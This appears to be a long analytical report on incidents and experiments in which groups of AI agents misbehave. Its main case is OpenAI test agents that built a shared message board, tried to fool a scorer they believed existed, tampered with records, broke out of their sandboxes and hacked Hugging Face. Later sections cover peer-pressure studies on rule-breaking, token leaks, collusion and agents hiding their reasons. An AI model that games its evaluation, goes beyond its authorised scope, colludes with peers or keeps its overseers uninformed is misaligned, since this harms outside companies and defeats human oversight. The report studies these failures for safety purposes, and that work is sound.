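The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent gets a program with a known vulnerability and must exploit it to retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proves the agent got in. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it used any other approach. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents in separate sandboxes. The limits on how much work each agent could do varied, and some agents could run for days.

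Many of the tasks had no solution. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be exploited through the given vulnerability, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI did not plan to release this model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure how well the models could hack.

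The sandboxes shared one service, a store of software packages called Artifactory. An agent that named itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, worked out that the task's vulnerability could never reveal the flag. It had also noticed that other agents were using the same store. On the evening of 8 July it left a short message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. PHASEONE10841 apparently thought the others had all discovered messaging at the same moment, and did not realise how much its own message had inspired them.

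By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They were at most about 6% of the agents that OpenAI had launched, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000.

According to Wijk and colleagues, posting on the main board took only the permissions that every agent needed to install packages. Rose and colleagues instead described the agents as exploiting a flaw in the package software to build their channels. The agents did exploit flaws in Artifactory, but to reach the internet and gain more control over the service.

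### Fooling a scorer that did not exist

Within hours, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags and could produce the correct flag for any task. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would read the record of each agent's work and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. They called an agent that had already seen its flag "poisoned". Over the next two days, the agents on the board worked mostly on ways to get round this scorer. They tried to swap the target programs for easier ones, tamper with their own records, and interfere with the grading.

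As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI used no such scorer, and an agent could have passed just by submitting its flag. The agents could not easily discover their mistake, because each one stopped running after it submitted and could not tell the others whether it had passed. Much of what they did next, including the attack on Hugging Face, was largely an attempt to get past the scorer they mistakenly believed was there.

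### Coordinators, owners and recruiters

About ten hours after the board began, another agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. OpenAI has redacted part of its name, so it is called PHASEONE-big here. It asked for PHASEONE10841's notes. PHASEONE10841 reasoned that PHASEONE-big could take over the research, and sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects.

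PHASEONE-big saw "too many duplicate efforts" on the board and decided to delegate and "not own everything". When it began work on tampering with records, for example, it split the problem among itself and two other agents. It told them which parts to take, which to leave alone because another agent had them, and where to report. It soon handed out seven more assignments in the same area. Some agents became "owners" of a project and passed parts of it on to others. For risky experiments, PHASEONE-big often appointed a long-running agent as a recruiter to find agents near the end of their budgets and persuade them to volunteer.

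PHASEONE-big sent hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that these made up about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active, though they combined two ways of counting and call the figure uncertain. Nine of 30 agents they picked at random had received work that traced back to PHASEONE-big.

In ChatDev, an agent is chief executive because its prompt assigns it that role. PHASEONE-big had no rank and no evident means of punishing an agent that ignored it. But it had its predecessor's notes and enough budget to finish long projects, which probably made it worth listening to. Nobody has tested why the other agents accepted its assignments.

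PHASEONE-big was not the mastermind. Before it arrived, agents were already busy on the board and had a method for producing flags. Its share of assignments fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% on 11 July, when other agents took charge of the attack on Hugging Face. Orders were also a small part of the traffic. Leaving out files, just over half of the messages that Wijk and colleagues could categorise shared information or ideas, and just over a quarter were questions or requests. Only about one in twenty were coordination, such as claiming a task, proposing a plan or calling a halt.

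### Holds, vetoes and signatures

Hundreds of agents were now using the same files and stolen access, and they got in each other's way. Most of the rules they developed to deal with this started as one agent's fix for a local problem.

For example, one agent created a personal mailbox on 9 July and announced it, but nobody ever posted there. About five hours later, a second agent had trouble with the number of entries on the board and apparently reinvented the mailbox. The agent it was writing to on the same task eventually used that mailbox and set up another. Later, a different agent came across a mailbox, reasoned that the convention would make its own messages easier to find, and copied it. By 13 July, agents had sent more than 19,000 messages that used mailboxes.

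Rules about who could act developed in a similar way. An agent could claim ownership of a shared resource, ask others to hold off, or announce a plan and wait for vetoes. In one team, agent B was responsible for a file that all of them needed. The file disappeared and B did not respond. Agent D had a spare copy but hesitated because only B was supposed to write to that location. D looked up how long a colleague had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown, and uploaded the copy when nobody objected. B later returned, thanked D for taking over, and held off making changes itself.

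The rules did not always work. One agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes, and went ahead before anyone could reply. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite its request to hold.

On 13 July, one agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. Agents responded with cryptographic signatures, which let a reader check that a message came from whoever first claimed the name. At least 19 agents published keys, and they signed 429 messages that day. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

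Most of these rules protected the agents' projects from each other but did not protect outsiders. An agent that obeyed every hold and veto could still break into another company's servers. One agent found credentials for a cloud service and reasoned that it was free to see what they gave access to, because the board had not prohibited it.

### Agents that gave up their own runs

The group could answer some of its questions only if an agent was willing to risk its own task. To learn how the scoring worked, an agent had to submit its answer and leave behind a script that would report to the board after the agent had stopped. The script could benefit only other agents, and if it malfunctioned, the agent that left it could fail.

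Agents near the end of their budgets volunteered, and several described what they were doing as altruistic. But when the agent that had proposed the idea had its own turn, it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the likely benefit and deleted its script minutes before submitting.

Other experiments ended badly. In one, an agent urged another, which had little budget left, to test whether it could force its own sandbox to restart. The second agent volunteered, announced the test, and never posted again. Within ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat it.

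Later recruiters applied more pressure. An agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated to submit early for an experiment because it would forfeit its chance of passing. Others told it to submit immediately. It concluded that its chance of passing was already close to zero because it was poisoned, and called the sacrifice "rational". Wijk and colleagues did not find out how the experiment went.

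The best-documented negotiation concerned an agent called KAM1196A. Part of the group hoped that if an agent brought down its own target program, the system would replace the program with an easier version that the group had prepared. Otherwise, the agent would lose its target permanently and almost certainly fail. KAM1196A promised to try. It wrote in its notes that the coordinator was counting on the sacrifice, and added, "We should obey collective."

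Then KAM1196A tried to postpone the experiment for two hours. Another agent, ARVO36861B, urged it to go ahead as promised. ARVO36861B argued that KAM1196A was already poisoned and so had no score to lose, while the result would save hundreds of others. Its message ended with "please honor commit".

KAM1196A considered this at some length. The step was irreversible, and its "gut" was against throwing away the rest of its budget. But it decided to keep its promise, reasoning that this was fair and consistent, that the information would be valuable to many agents, and that its own mistake with the flag had made its run worth less.

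ARVO36861B relied on a promise, the number of agents who would benefit, and the claim that KAM1196A had nothing to lose. It made no threats. The claim that KAM1196A had nothing to lose was probably false, because if OpenAI had no scorer checking for poisoned agents, KAM1196A could have passed by submitting its flag. In its message, ARVO36861B seems to have asked KAM1196A to submit a wrong answer instead, which would have meant giving up that pass.

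Wijk and colleagues pieced the message together from two fragments and are not certain that it is accurate. They also could not confirm that KAM1196A carried out the experiment. They mention an agent of that name working on another project on the morning of 11 July, but they don't date the negotiation, so this doesn't show whether KAM1196A carried out the experiment.

These sacrifices fit poorly with Foxabbott and colleagues' definition of collusion, which requires every colluder to gain, because some of these agents expected to lose by cooperating.

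### From cheating on a test to attacking a company

The attack began as another attempt to learn about the scorer. On 9 July, PHASEONE10841 found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that it thought might contain useful records, and asked on the board whether anyone had login details. An agent called 38148c took up the search. On the morning of 10 July, it found working credentials that users had exposed on the internet and shared them with everyone.

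Early on 11 July, the same agent found a way to make one of Hugging Face's servers disclose private data. Another agent reproduced the result and posted instructions. A third dropped its own project, raised the alarm and set up a place on the board to organise the work. Hundreds of agents switched to this work during the day.

That afternoon, an agent called JAN183411 ran its own code on Hugging Face's servers. It became one of the main coordinators of the attack and assigned other agents to separate "lanes". OpenAI reports that agents eventually ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling one machine to having administrative access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

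At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents, including JAN183411, stopped at the same moment. The 11 agents that the investigators' software ranked as the most important coordinators had all stopped by early that morning. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended these runs, but do not know which. The attack shrank, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its agents might be responsible.

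### Why so many joined

Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started. Over 90% of them quickly joined in, though some may have done so only briefly. These agents had already spent hours on a board devoted largely to cheating, so this figure can't be taken as the share of all agents that would attack a company if they had the chance.

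To find out why agents joined, the investigators had a language model read the records of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason found in the agent's record | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or other agents' records | 89 |
| Infrastructure or credentials to share | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
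| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The model judged that understanding or reaching the scorer was the main reason for about 60 of them, and finding solutions or records for about 30. OpenAI instead emphasizes that agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, since most agents had both reasons, and an agent might want other agents' records to learn about the scorer. But the investigators' account better explains why agents that already knew how to produce their flags kept going. Not every agent had a definite plan. Before its breakthrough, JAN183411 reasoned that even if everything else failed, the stolen logs might contain something new and help the "broader ecosystem".

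The agents often acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was not what they had been asked to do. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another conceded that the attack was "outside intended scope", then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In Zeng and Rudzicz's games, GPT-4.1 also recognised that the secret tools were unfair and took them anyway. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was a legitimate part of the test, but they checked only 10 to 30 records for this.

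### The agents that refused or objected

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that examined another agent's uploads to Hugging Face, decided they were malicious, and refused outright to take part. They don't say how common such refusals were. At most about 50 of the 533 agents stayed out of the attack, and some of those may have done so only because they were busy with other work.

A second agent had gained access that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. It decided that using this access would be an enormous ethical risk and did not use it, but it kept using its stolen credentials to look around.

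The most effective objection was a veto made under the board's own rules. An agent found it could send email from a system the group had broken into, and considered asking a researcher for access to a private dataset. It was unsure whether this was appropriate, so it asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, meaning manipulating people to get access, and the first agent dropped it. The objector was apparently 38148c, which had found the Hugging Face credentials and made the first breakthrough, so it evidently considered deceiving a person worse than breaking into a server.

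None of the objectors told a human. In about 1,300 records, the investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered doing so. One agent reasoned that its task did not include reporting exposed credentials. Others saw no way to report anything and did not look for one. Some took their concerns to the message board instead, as if it were the responsible authority.

### Boards before and after July

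Impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between peers had come together before the incident, which OpenAI attributes to a "rare and unexpected confluence" of the three. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach and left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May they were using information from this earlier message board to get onto the internet. On 27 June, OpenAI's security staff traced suspicious activity to agents using Artifactory as a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

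In early July, heavy use by the agents brought the service down. OpenAI rebuilt it on 6 July, which erased the old messages, and restarted the tests the next day. A new board appeared on 8 July, and the board founded by PHASEONE10841 overtook it within hours. The models still tended to create such boards even after losing the old messages.

Agents that may never have run at the same time also cooperated after the attack. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found code and security keys that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage, and used them to regain administrative control of the service.

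OpenAI's researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to improvise several kinds of message board since at least May. Wijk and colleagues also mention reports of improvised boards in incidents involving other companies' agents, so the tendency may not be specific to OpenAI's training.

### Weighing the explanations

Impossible tasks go a long way towards explaining which agents came to the board. The tasks that no model had ever solved were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other:

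(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

Time may explain part of this, since agents with unsolved tasks keep working for longer, and OpenAI found that agents allowed to work for longer were more likely to take part in the board. An impossible task gives an agent a reason to look for help or to cheat, but it doesn't explain why an agent would sacrifice its own run for strangers.

Training probably explains why the agents cooperated so readily. OpenAI trains its frontier models to work together through an official tool. When it reviewed the training records, it found rare cases in which agents had improvised other channels and training had reinforced this. In one of the training runs behind the internal model, unauthorised communication stayed about equally common, but its more serious forms, such as passing on data that agents were not meant to share, rose sharply. OpenAI also says that the earlier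 board was available while the internal model was in training, so the model may have learned to communicate in this way as well as to collaborate more generally.

A rough comparison of the two models supports the same conclusion. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 10% of the records that the investigators selected for mentioning the main board (122 of 1,196), but only about 5% of the agents in the attack. If both figures are right, a Sol agent that came across the board was about half as likely to join the attack as one running on the internal model. The two groups may also have differed in their tasks, their budgets and when they ran.

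The agents' disposition to help peers is most visible in the sacrifices and in how much they shared freely. Agents posted discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and passed on their notes as their runs ended. Explicit trades were rare, and Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of agents trying to live off the work of others. But many of the volunteers thought they were giving up very little, because they believed they were poisoned or had little budget left. Helping peers also appeared in only 21 of the 100 records of agents joining the attack, while far more mentioned the scorer.

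Some agents may have treated requests from peers as instructions. OpenAI had trained them to take on work that other agents delegate, and a message on the board could look much like a legitimate assignment. KAM1196A's remark about obeying the collective fits this explanation well, as does the vetoed email, which shows that deference could also prevent harm. But only 25 of the 100 agents cited an assignment or a division of labour when they joined the attack. Most of the others may have joined simply because they saw hundreds of peers working on something promising, which would be conformity rather than obedience. Telling the two apart cleanly requires controlled experiments on peer influence, because the records are not enough.

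My best guess is that the agents attacked mainly out of self-interest, in the narrow sense that each expected to learn something that would help it pass. Training and peer influence then explain why so many acted together, and why some continued after they had nothing left to gain.

All of these tendencies seem changeable. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into off-limits infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1% of its original level when the model ran with the software and system prompt of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, which include instructions to stay within bounds. The test did not include a board with hundreds of other agents already at work, so the instructions might be less effective in a situation like July's.

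### How far the evidence can be trusted

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. The period covered formally began on 26 June, but virtually all the records dated from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded how the behaviour arose in training, so the claims about training rest on OpenAI's word.

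OpenAI could also remove anything that was not already public. It allowed the investigators to quote only 30 excerpts from the agents' notes, and they had to paraphrase the rest. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they mark a removal. They also acknowledge that they wanted companies to remain willing to invite outsiders and that this affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their findings.

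Wijk and colleagues believe their records covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board. The agents had tampered with about 7% of the records. As far as the investigators could see, these were all small tests, but more skilful tampering would have been harder to notice.

The larger problem is that Wijk and colleagues delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, because there was far too much material for three people to read. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One summary did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description. The investigators found no deliberate lies, but are not confident that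 they would have caught them. The table of reasons depends heavily on the agents' judgement, and the investigators had no time to check its classifications in detail. The broad facts, such as the number of agents and messages, depend on it little.

A chain of thought is also imperfect evidence of why a model acted. An agent that mentioned what its peers were doing might have done the same thing alone. Rerunning the internal model in the same situation with and without the board would help test this, but the investigators had no access to the model. OpenAI told them that its own researchers no longer had access either, because the company had locked it away after the incident.

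## Experiments on how peers change one agent's behaviour

Prompted by the Hugging Face attack, two companies ran experiments on how peers affect what an agent does. Check Point, a security firm, scripted everything one agent read from its teammates. AE Studio sent coding agents to a forum full of other agents. Both companies have commercial interests, and there is no sign that either study was peer reviewed. *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, by Laurmaa, an engineer at Check Point, describes the first experiment and ends with a pitch for one of the company's products.

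### A forbidden folder and ten teammates

Check Point's agent worked in a finance team and had to write a report using a file from a folder it was forbidden to open. It could obey only by reporting that it was blocked and asking for help. Before each step, it read a shared board with updates from ten teammates. Only the tested agent ran on a model. The researchers wrote the teammates' messages in advance, so they could repeat each condition hundreds of times and change one thing at a time.

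The researchers tuned the scenario so that the agent would open the folder in about half of the runs without a push from its teammates, so the rate could either rise or fall under their influence. Without that push, the agent actually opened the folder in 33% of runs in one series and 44% in another.

In some runs, the teammates argued for breaking the rule in one of three ways. In the first, they insisted that the restriction had been lifted and that several of them had already read the file. In the second, they said a quick look would do little harm compared with leaving three tickets blocked. In the third, a teammate that had helped the agent earlier asked it to return the favour. In other runs, teammates first promised to respect the rule, then posted that they had reconsidered and opened the file. They gave no reason and didn't ask the agent to do the same.

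| What the teammates did | Violations without it (%) | Violations with it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Insisted that the restriction had been lifted | 33 | 11 |
| Compared costs and benefits | 33 | 9 |
| Asked for a favour in return | 33 | 17 |
| One reversed its position | 33 | 48 |
| Four reversed | 44 | 74 |
| Eight reversed | 44 | 98 |

The increase from 44% to 98% is far too large to be chance. The effect of a single reversal is less certain, because it is only 15 points and the two baselines differ by 11. Laurmaa attributes the difference between the baselines to randomness in the agents' behaviour, but chance would seldom produce a gap that large over hundreds of runs. The scenario probably also changed a little between the two series. Laurmaa compares each result with the baseline from its own series, which mostly corrects for this.

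### Why an argument can fail where an example works

Laurmaa suggests that a teammate who agrees with a rule and then drops it seems to have learned something new, while an agent can easily recognise pressure from one who pushes for a violation from the start. This explanation is plausible for a model whose training included attempts to talk it out of its instructions. When a teammate told the agent it was choosing the worse option, the agent replied that the rule was "categorical".

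Such a reply may also have its own effect, because each rebuttal reminds the agent of the rule. After a silent reversal, the agent has nothing to rebut, so it doesn't get this reminder.

In one run that Laurmaa describes, a teammate promised to obey and six others agreed. The agent then posted that "all agents confirm restriction is explicit", citing their agreement as part of its case for obeying. When they changed course, it lost that support and opened the folder on its next turn. It had relied on the rule itself when responding to the arguments.

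People sometimes resist pressure too. NUS Computing's *When AI Talks in Groups* reports that five AI agents who disagreed with a person were less persuasive than three. The researchers attribute this to reactance, the tendency to resist when one's freedom to decide seems threatened. By contrast, Check Point's agent yielded more to eight reversals than to four, so if it had anything like reactance, it was triggered by being pressed rather than by being outnumbered.

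Redwood Research had suggested a different mechanism, in which training agents to work for other agents may give them a drive to help their peers that is strong enough to outweigh their other training. A misbehaving agent could then recruit others by asking for help or by showing them what it was doing. The reversals fit recruitment by example, but asking for a favour roughly halved the violations, which is evidence against recruitment by request in this setting.

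### Cases where a proposal was enough

Agents can talk each other into things. Rzeczpospolita's *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę* describes an experiment in which Shi, Zhang and Yang, of Stanford and Georgia Tech, paired agents that checked each other's work over ten tasks. An agent was allowed to accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log of it. The logs averaged 5,289 characters, but an agent could send at most 1,000 per turn. Both agents earned points for correct verdicts, so following the rule meant rejecting good work and losing the reward.

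Collusion appeared in 94% of the sequences across ten models, but how it arose differed between models. Pairs running on Gemini 3.7 Flash usually negotiated, with one agent pointing out that the log could not fit and proposing that both accept. In pairs running on GPT-5.6 Luna, one agent usually broke the rule and collected the reward, and its partner then followed its example. Pairs running on Claude Opus 4.6 mostly started breaking the rule in parallel without discussing it, which does not require peer influence.

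The proposals may have worked for Gemini because they offered the partner a share of a reward. The rule also looked more like a design fault than a safeguard, and an agent running on a Qwen model reasoned that the rule was only a guideline. Check Point's cost-benefit argument also offered a gain, but for doing something explicitly prohibited, and Check Point tested only one model.

Urging by a peer may also work better when combined with other pressures. According to *승인은 나중에 받자” 부추기자…AI 에이전트, 기밀정보 무단 공개* (2026), a report in the South Korean newspaper 서울신문, researchers at NYU Abu Dhabi, McGill and elsewhere gave six models 3,360 office tasks and tested three kinds of pressure: a peer who recommended skipping a safety step, a superior who said approval could wait, and stored memories of earlier exceptions. Agents disclosed confidential information without permission 16.5% of the time with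 no pressure, 60.1% with two kinds combined and 50.3% with all three. These figures don't isolate the peer's effect, and the memories of earlier exceptions are themselves a kind of example.

### What Check Point's design cannot separate

The experiment shows that the teammates' messages caused the change. The task was impossible without the forbidden file in every run, so that cannot explain the difference between 44% and 98%. It is much less clear which features of the messages had this effect.

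Argument and example were not cleanly separate. The teammates who insisted that the restriction had been lifted also claimed that several of them had read the file, yet violations fell, so hearing that others have broken a rule is evidently not enough by itself to increase violations. Laurmaa reports no condition in which teammates open the folder from the beginning without either promising to obey or arguing. The broken promise may therefore matter more than the example.

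The agent might also have opened the folder because it believed the restriction had been lifted, rather than to conform. When it explained a violation, it cited an unverified message that the restriction no longer applied. Seeing eight colleagues refuse and then open the folder makes that message more believable. It would help to test this by having an administrator confirm the restriction after the colleagues change course. If violations stayed near 98%, a mistaken belief could not be the main cause.

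Each reversal also added a rule-breaker and removed an ally at the same time. Laurmaa compares the results to psychologist Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which people often went along with a clearly wrong majority but did so less when somebody else dissented. After eight reversals among ten teammates, the agent could have had at most two allies left. Keeping the number of allies fixed while adding rule-breakers would show which change matters.

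Tuning the scenario makes the results look more general than they are. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) found that models' opinions follow an S-curve as peer pressure rises. They barely move at first, shift sharply around a threshold that differs between models, then level off. An agent that already breaks the rule in 44% of runs is on the steep part of such a curve, where added pressure has the most effect.

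A rough calculation shows what this could mean for a better-behaved agent. Odds are the chance of a violation divided by the chance of none, and eight reversals multiplied them by

(0.98 / 0.02) / (0.44 / 0.56) ≈ 62.

Four reversals multiplied the agent's odds of breaking the rule by about 3.6. If the same factors applied to an agent that broke the rule only 1% of the time, four reversals would raise its rate to about 3.5% and eight to about 39%. The factors may not carry over, but an agent that looks safe in a test with a few bad colleagues could still be vulnerable to a larger number of them.

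Laurmaa identifies the model only as a leading frontier model. @IT's *「AIは仲間がルールを破ると自分も破る」 違反率98％の実験結果が人間過ぎた* notes that a result from one model in one controlled scenario does not show that the rate would be the same elsewhere. The scripted teammates couldn't respond to the agent, so it could not persuade them. But in a follow-up, messages from agents that had actually broken the rule were as influential as the scripted ones.

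### Reasons the agent never gave

After at least one teammate had reversed, the agent broke the rule more than 400 times and never named a teammate as a reason. It gave no explanation in about 90% of those cases, so any suggestion of concealment rests on about 40 explanations, all of which cited the message that the restriction had been lifted.

Those explanations could be sincere but incomplete. Newport's *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* cites studies in which models produced plausible reasoning unrelated to how they had reached their answers. An investigator who reads only one agent's log after an incident could easily miss the cause, which supports Check Point's advice to record every message an agent saw and in what order.

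### A forum that wanted a secret

In an AE Studio experiment, agents had to repair a broken pricing service. Each had a secret token, similar to a password, and explicit instructions not to share it. A forum with 24 other agents contained the solution, but they requested the token first and told the newcomer to run a setup script it had no reason to trust. TechRadar's *I would imagine this being a problem not only for secret keys* reports that agents leaked the token in 15% of 181 trials and ran the script in 24%. On an ordinary forum, the rates were 2% and 0%.

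In this experiment the peers made an open demand and some agents gave in, whereas the agent in Check Point's argument conditions did not. The peers also offered something valuable in return, so the test resembles a trade more than an attempt at persuasion.

The comparison with the ordinary forum is hard to interpret. If nobody in that forum asked for the token or the script, near-zero rates would be expected, and the difference would measure the effect of asking. It would not show that 24 agents are more persuasive than one. A forum with a single helper making the same demands would be a better control.

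AE Studio also tried 49 runs in which the task did not mention the forum. According to Head Topics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests*, a second-hand account, 80% of the agents opened it anyway and 59% signed up. ETV Bharat's *AI Agents Security Risk* (2026) quotes a social media post saying that only leftover notes pointed these agents to the forum. Five agents ran the script and three posted the token, so most of those that signed up kept it secret.

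In some trials, the researchers told the agent that this was its last attempt and that another agent would replace it if it failed. Of the agents under this threat, 34% ran the script, compared with 19% of the others. If both groups belong to the 181 trials, the overall rate of 24% implies that about a third of the trials included the threat. The difference would then be about two standard errors, so the threat probably had an effect, but its size is uncertain.

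The models differed greatly. GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request from the forum in 50 trials, though this is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 accounted for much of the leaked material. TechRadar emphasises that these models are cheaper, while Diogo de Lucena, AE Studio's chief scientist, emphasises that they are open-weight, which he considers makes safeguards harder to maintain. The test can't separate the effects of price, openness and training. Head Topics reports that content filters cut short the trials of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The 15% is therefore an average over very different models, some only partly tested, and a poor estimate for any one of them.

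Few agents volunteered what they had done, but most admitted it when asked:

| Action | Agents that did it | Told the user unprompted | Admitted it when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked the token | 43 | 8 | 43 |
| Ran the script | 117 | 15 | 109 |

These counts are larger than 15% and 24% of 181, so they must include agents from other runs. They also concern a different kind of honesty, because AE Studio asked its agents what they had done, whereas Check Point looked for its agent's reasons in written explanations, which the agent mostly didn't give. Asking a direct question after each task would be an easy way to catch actions that an agent left out of its account, but an agent that admits opening a folder may still give the wrong reason for it.

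### Agents that resisted or raised the alarm

Peers can also make an agent more careful. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes two weeks in February 2026 in which 20 researchers tried to break a group of agents in a live laboratory. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. They had email accounts, memory, a chat server that some of them shared, and nearly unrestricted control of their own machines. Of the 16 cases on the study's timeline, eight are labelled "harmful", four "community" and four "defensive". In some cases agents resisted manipulation or warned one another, but in others unsafe practices spread between them.

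Persistent requests from people could also succeed. An agent called Ash agreed to keep a secret for a researcher who was not its owner, and she then pressed it to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so after more pressure and two confirmations it reset its email setup and lost access to its mail. Ash was not breaking a rule as explicit as Check Point's, which may be why repeated requests worked better.

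Shapira and colleagues wanted to establish which failures are possible, which takes only one example of each, and did not try to measure how often they happen. The defensive cases are likewise evidence that agents can resist and warn each other, but not of how often they do, so they can't be compared with the 15% and 98% rates. People also started most of the agents' actions, so the study is weaker evidence of what agents would do on their own.

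Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes more forceful objections among DeepMind's mathematics agents after some of them exploited the notation to claim they had solved problems. One agent warned its peers privately, filed bug reports demanding disqualifications, and stopped proving theorems until somebody restored the integrity of the exercise. Another posted on the public message board that it had reported the exploit to the organisers. A third asked the organisers to remove the cheating agents' credit and reopen the problems, but it also suspected that the exercise was a test of its alignment, which could have influenced its behaviour.

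Unlike the Hugging Face objectors, these agents complained to the organisers, and having someone in charge to complain to probably helped. Laurmaa reports no condition in which a teammate objects after the others reverse. Such a condition would be worth testing, because Asch's results suggest that even a single dissenter might keep the agent out of the folder.

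## How the failure of a group differs from the failure of a single model

Check Point's experiment showed that messages from a team can change what one agent does. An operator choosing between a single agent and a team faces the broader question of whether the team will do harm that the same model would not do alone. Comparing the number of harmful results doesn't answer this, because a team usually gets more attempts and more computation than one agent, and its members also divide the work and influence one another. Any of these four differences could explain a higher rate of harm.

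### What a team adds

Suppose an agent complies with a certain kind of harmful request 5% of the time. If seven such agents decide independently, the chance that at least one complies is

1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.30.

No agent in this group is worse than the original one. Asking a single agent seven times would also give a 30% chance.

The figure applies only if one willing agent is enough. If at least four of the seven had to agree, the chance would be about 0.02%, and if all seven had to agree, it would be less than one in a billion. A group of independent agents can therefore be much more dangerous or much safer than its members, depending on how it makes decisions.

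A team that reads and writes ten times as much text as one agent may produce a more complete answer, harmful or not, but a single agent given the same extra computation might have done so too. Dividing the work can hide a harmful aim, as it did in the espionage campaign, or cause a safety requirement to get lost between the manager and the programmer. Mutual influence includes the imitation in Check Point's experiment and the domino effect that Tian and colleagues proposed for ChatDev. It can also spread a harmful instruction through a group if each agent that reads the instruction passes it on.

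Each of these needs its own comparison:

| What the team adds | What to compare the team with |
|---|---|
| More attempts | One agent that tries as many times |
| More computation | One agent with the same total budget |
| Divided labour | One agent that does the whole job with everything in view |
| Mutual influence | The same agents and tasks, with no messages between them |

Few of the experiments described so far make more than one of these comparisons.

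### Copies of one model

The calculation with seven agents assumed independence, which is a poor assumption for copies of the same model. A 5% compliance rate could mean that the model has a 5% chance of complying with each request, or that it always complies with 5% of requests and always refuses the rest. A test of one agent would give 5% in both cases, but the behavior of a group of seven copies would differ greatly between them.

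| Outcome for a random request | Every request carries a 5% risk | The same 5% of requests always succeed |
|---|---|---|
| At least one copy complies | 30% | 5% |
| At least four comply | 0.02% | 5% |
| All seven comply | Under one in a billion | 5% |

If all copies of a model fail together, adding copies doesn't make it more likely that at least one will fail, but a vote among them gives no protection. Real models are presumably somewhere between this case and one where copies fail independently.

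Anthropic collected examples of this similarity in its August 2026 study, which also reported price-fixing among sellers. In one test, 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, and 18 of them named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, more than half built one of two kinds of program.

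Agents that behave alike can cause a failure that one agent could not. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. They all began checking the queue automatically, up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted only 117 jobs. A single agent checking that often might have done little damage.

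The agents with the matching branch names had almost no time to copy one another, so mutual influence can't explain that case. But Anthropic chose these examples and gave no overall measure of how alike its agents were. It also expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all run on the same model.

### A swarm that searched for software flaws

Another of Anthropic's experiments shows most clearly why it is important to match scope and computation. Anthropic gave 45 agents their own machines and a shared forum, and told them all to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents to particular sections of the code.

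With Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinated swarm found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. The swarm also processed more tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes), 27 million compared with 6.5 million. Per million tokens, the swarm found 9.9 flaws and the independent agents found 3.2, which reduces the difference from nearly thirteenfold to threefold.

The swarm could also search anywhere, while the independent agents had to stay within each project's core code. Roughly half of the swarm's findings were outside that core. If only findings inside the core are counted, the swarm found about 4.9 flaws per million tokens, and Anthropic describes the two methods as comparable on this measure. Because one side had only 21 findings, the remaining gap is weak evidence that coordination helps.

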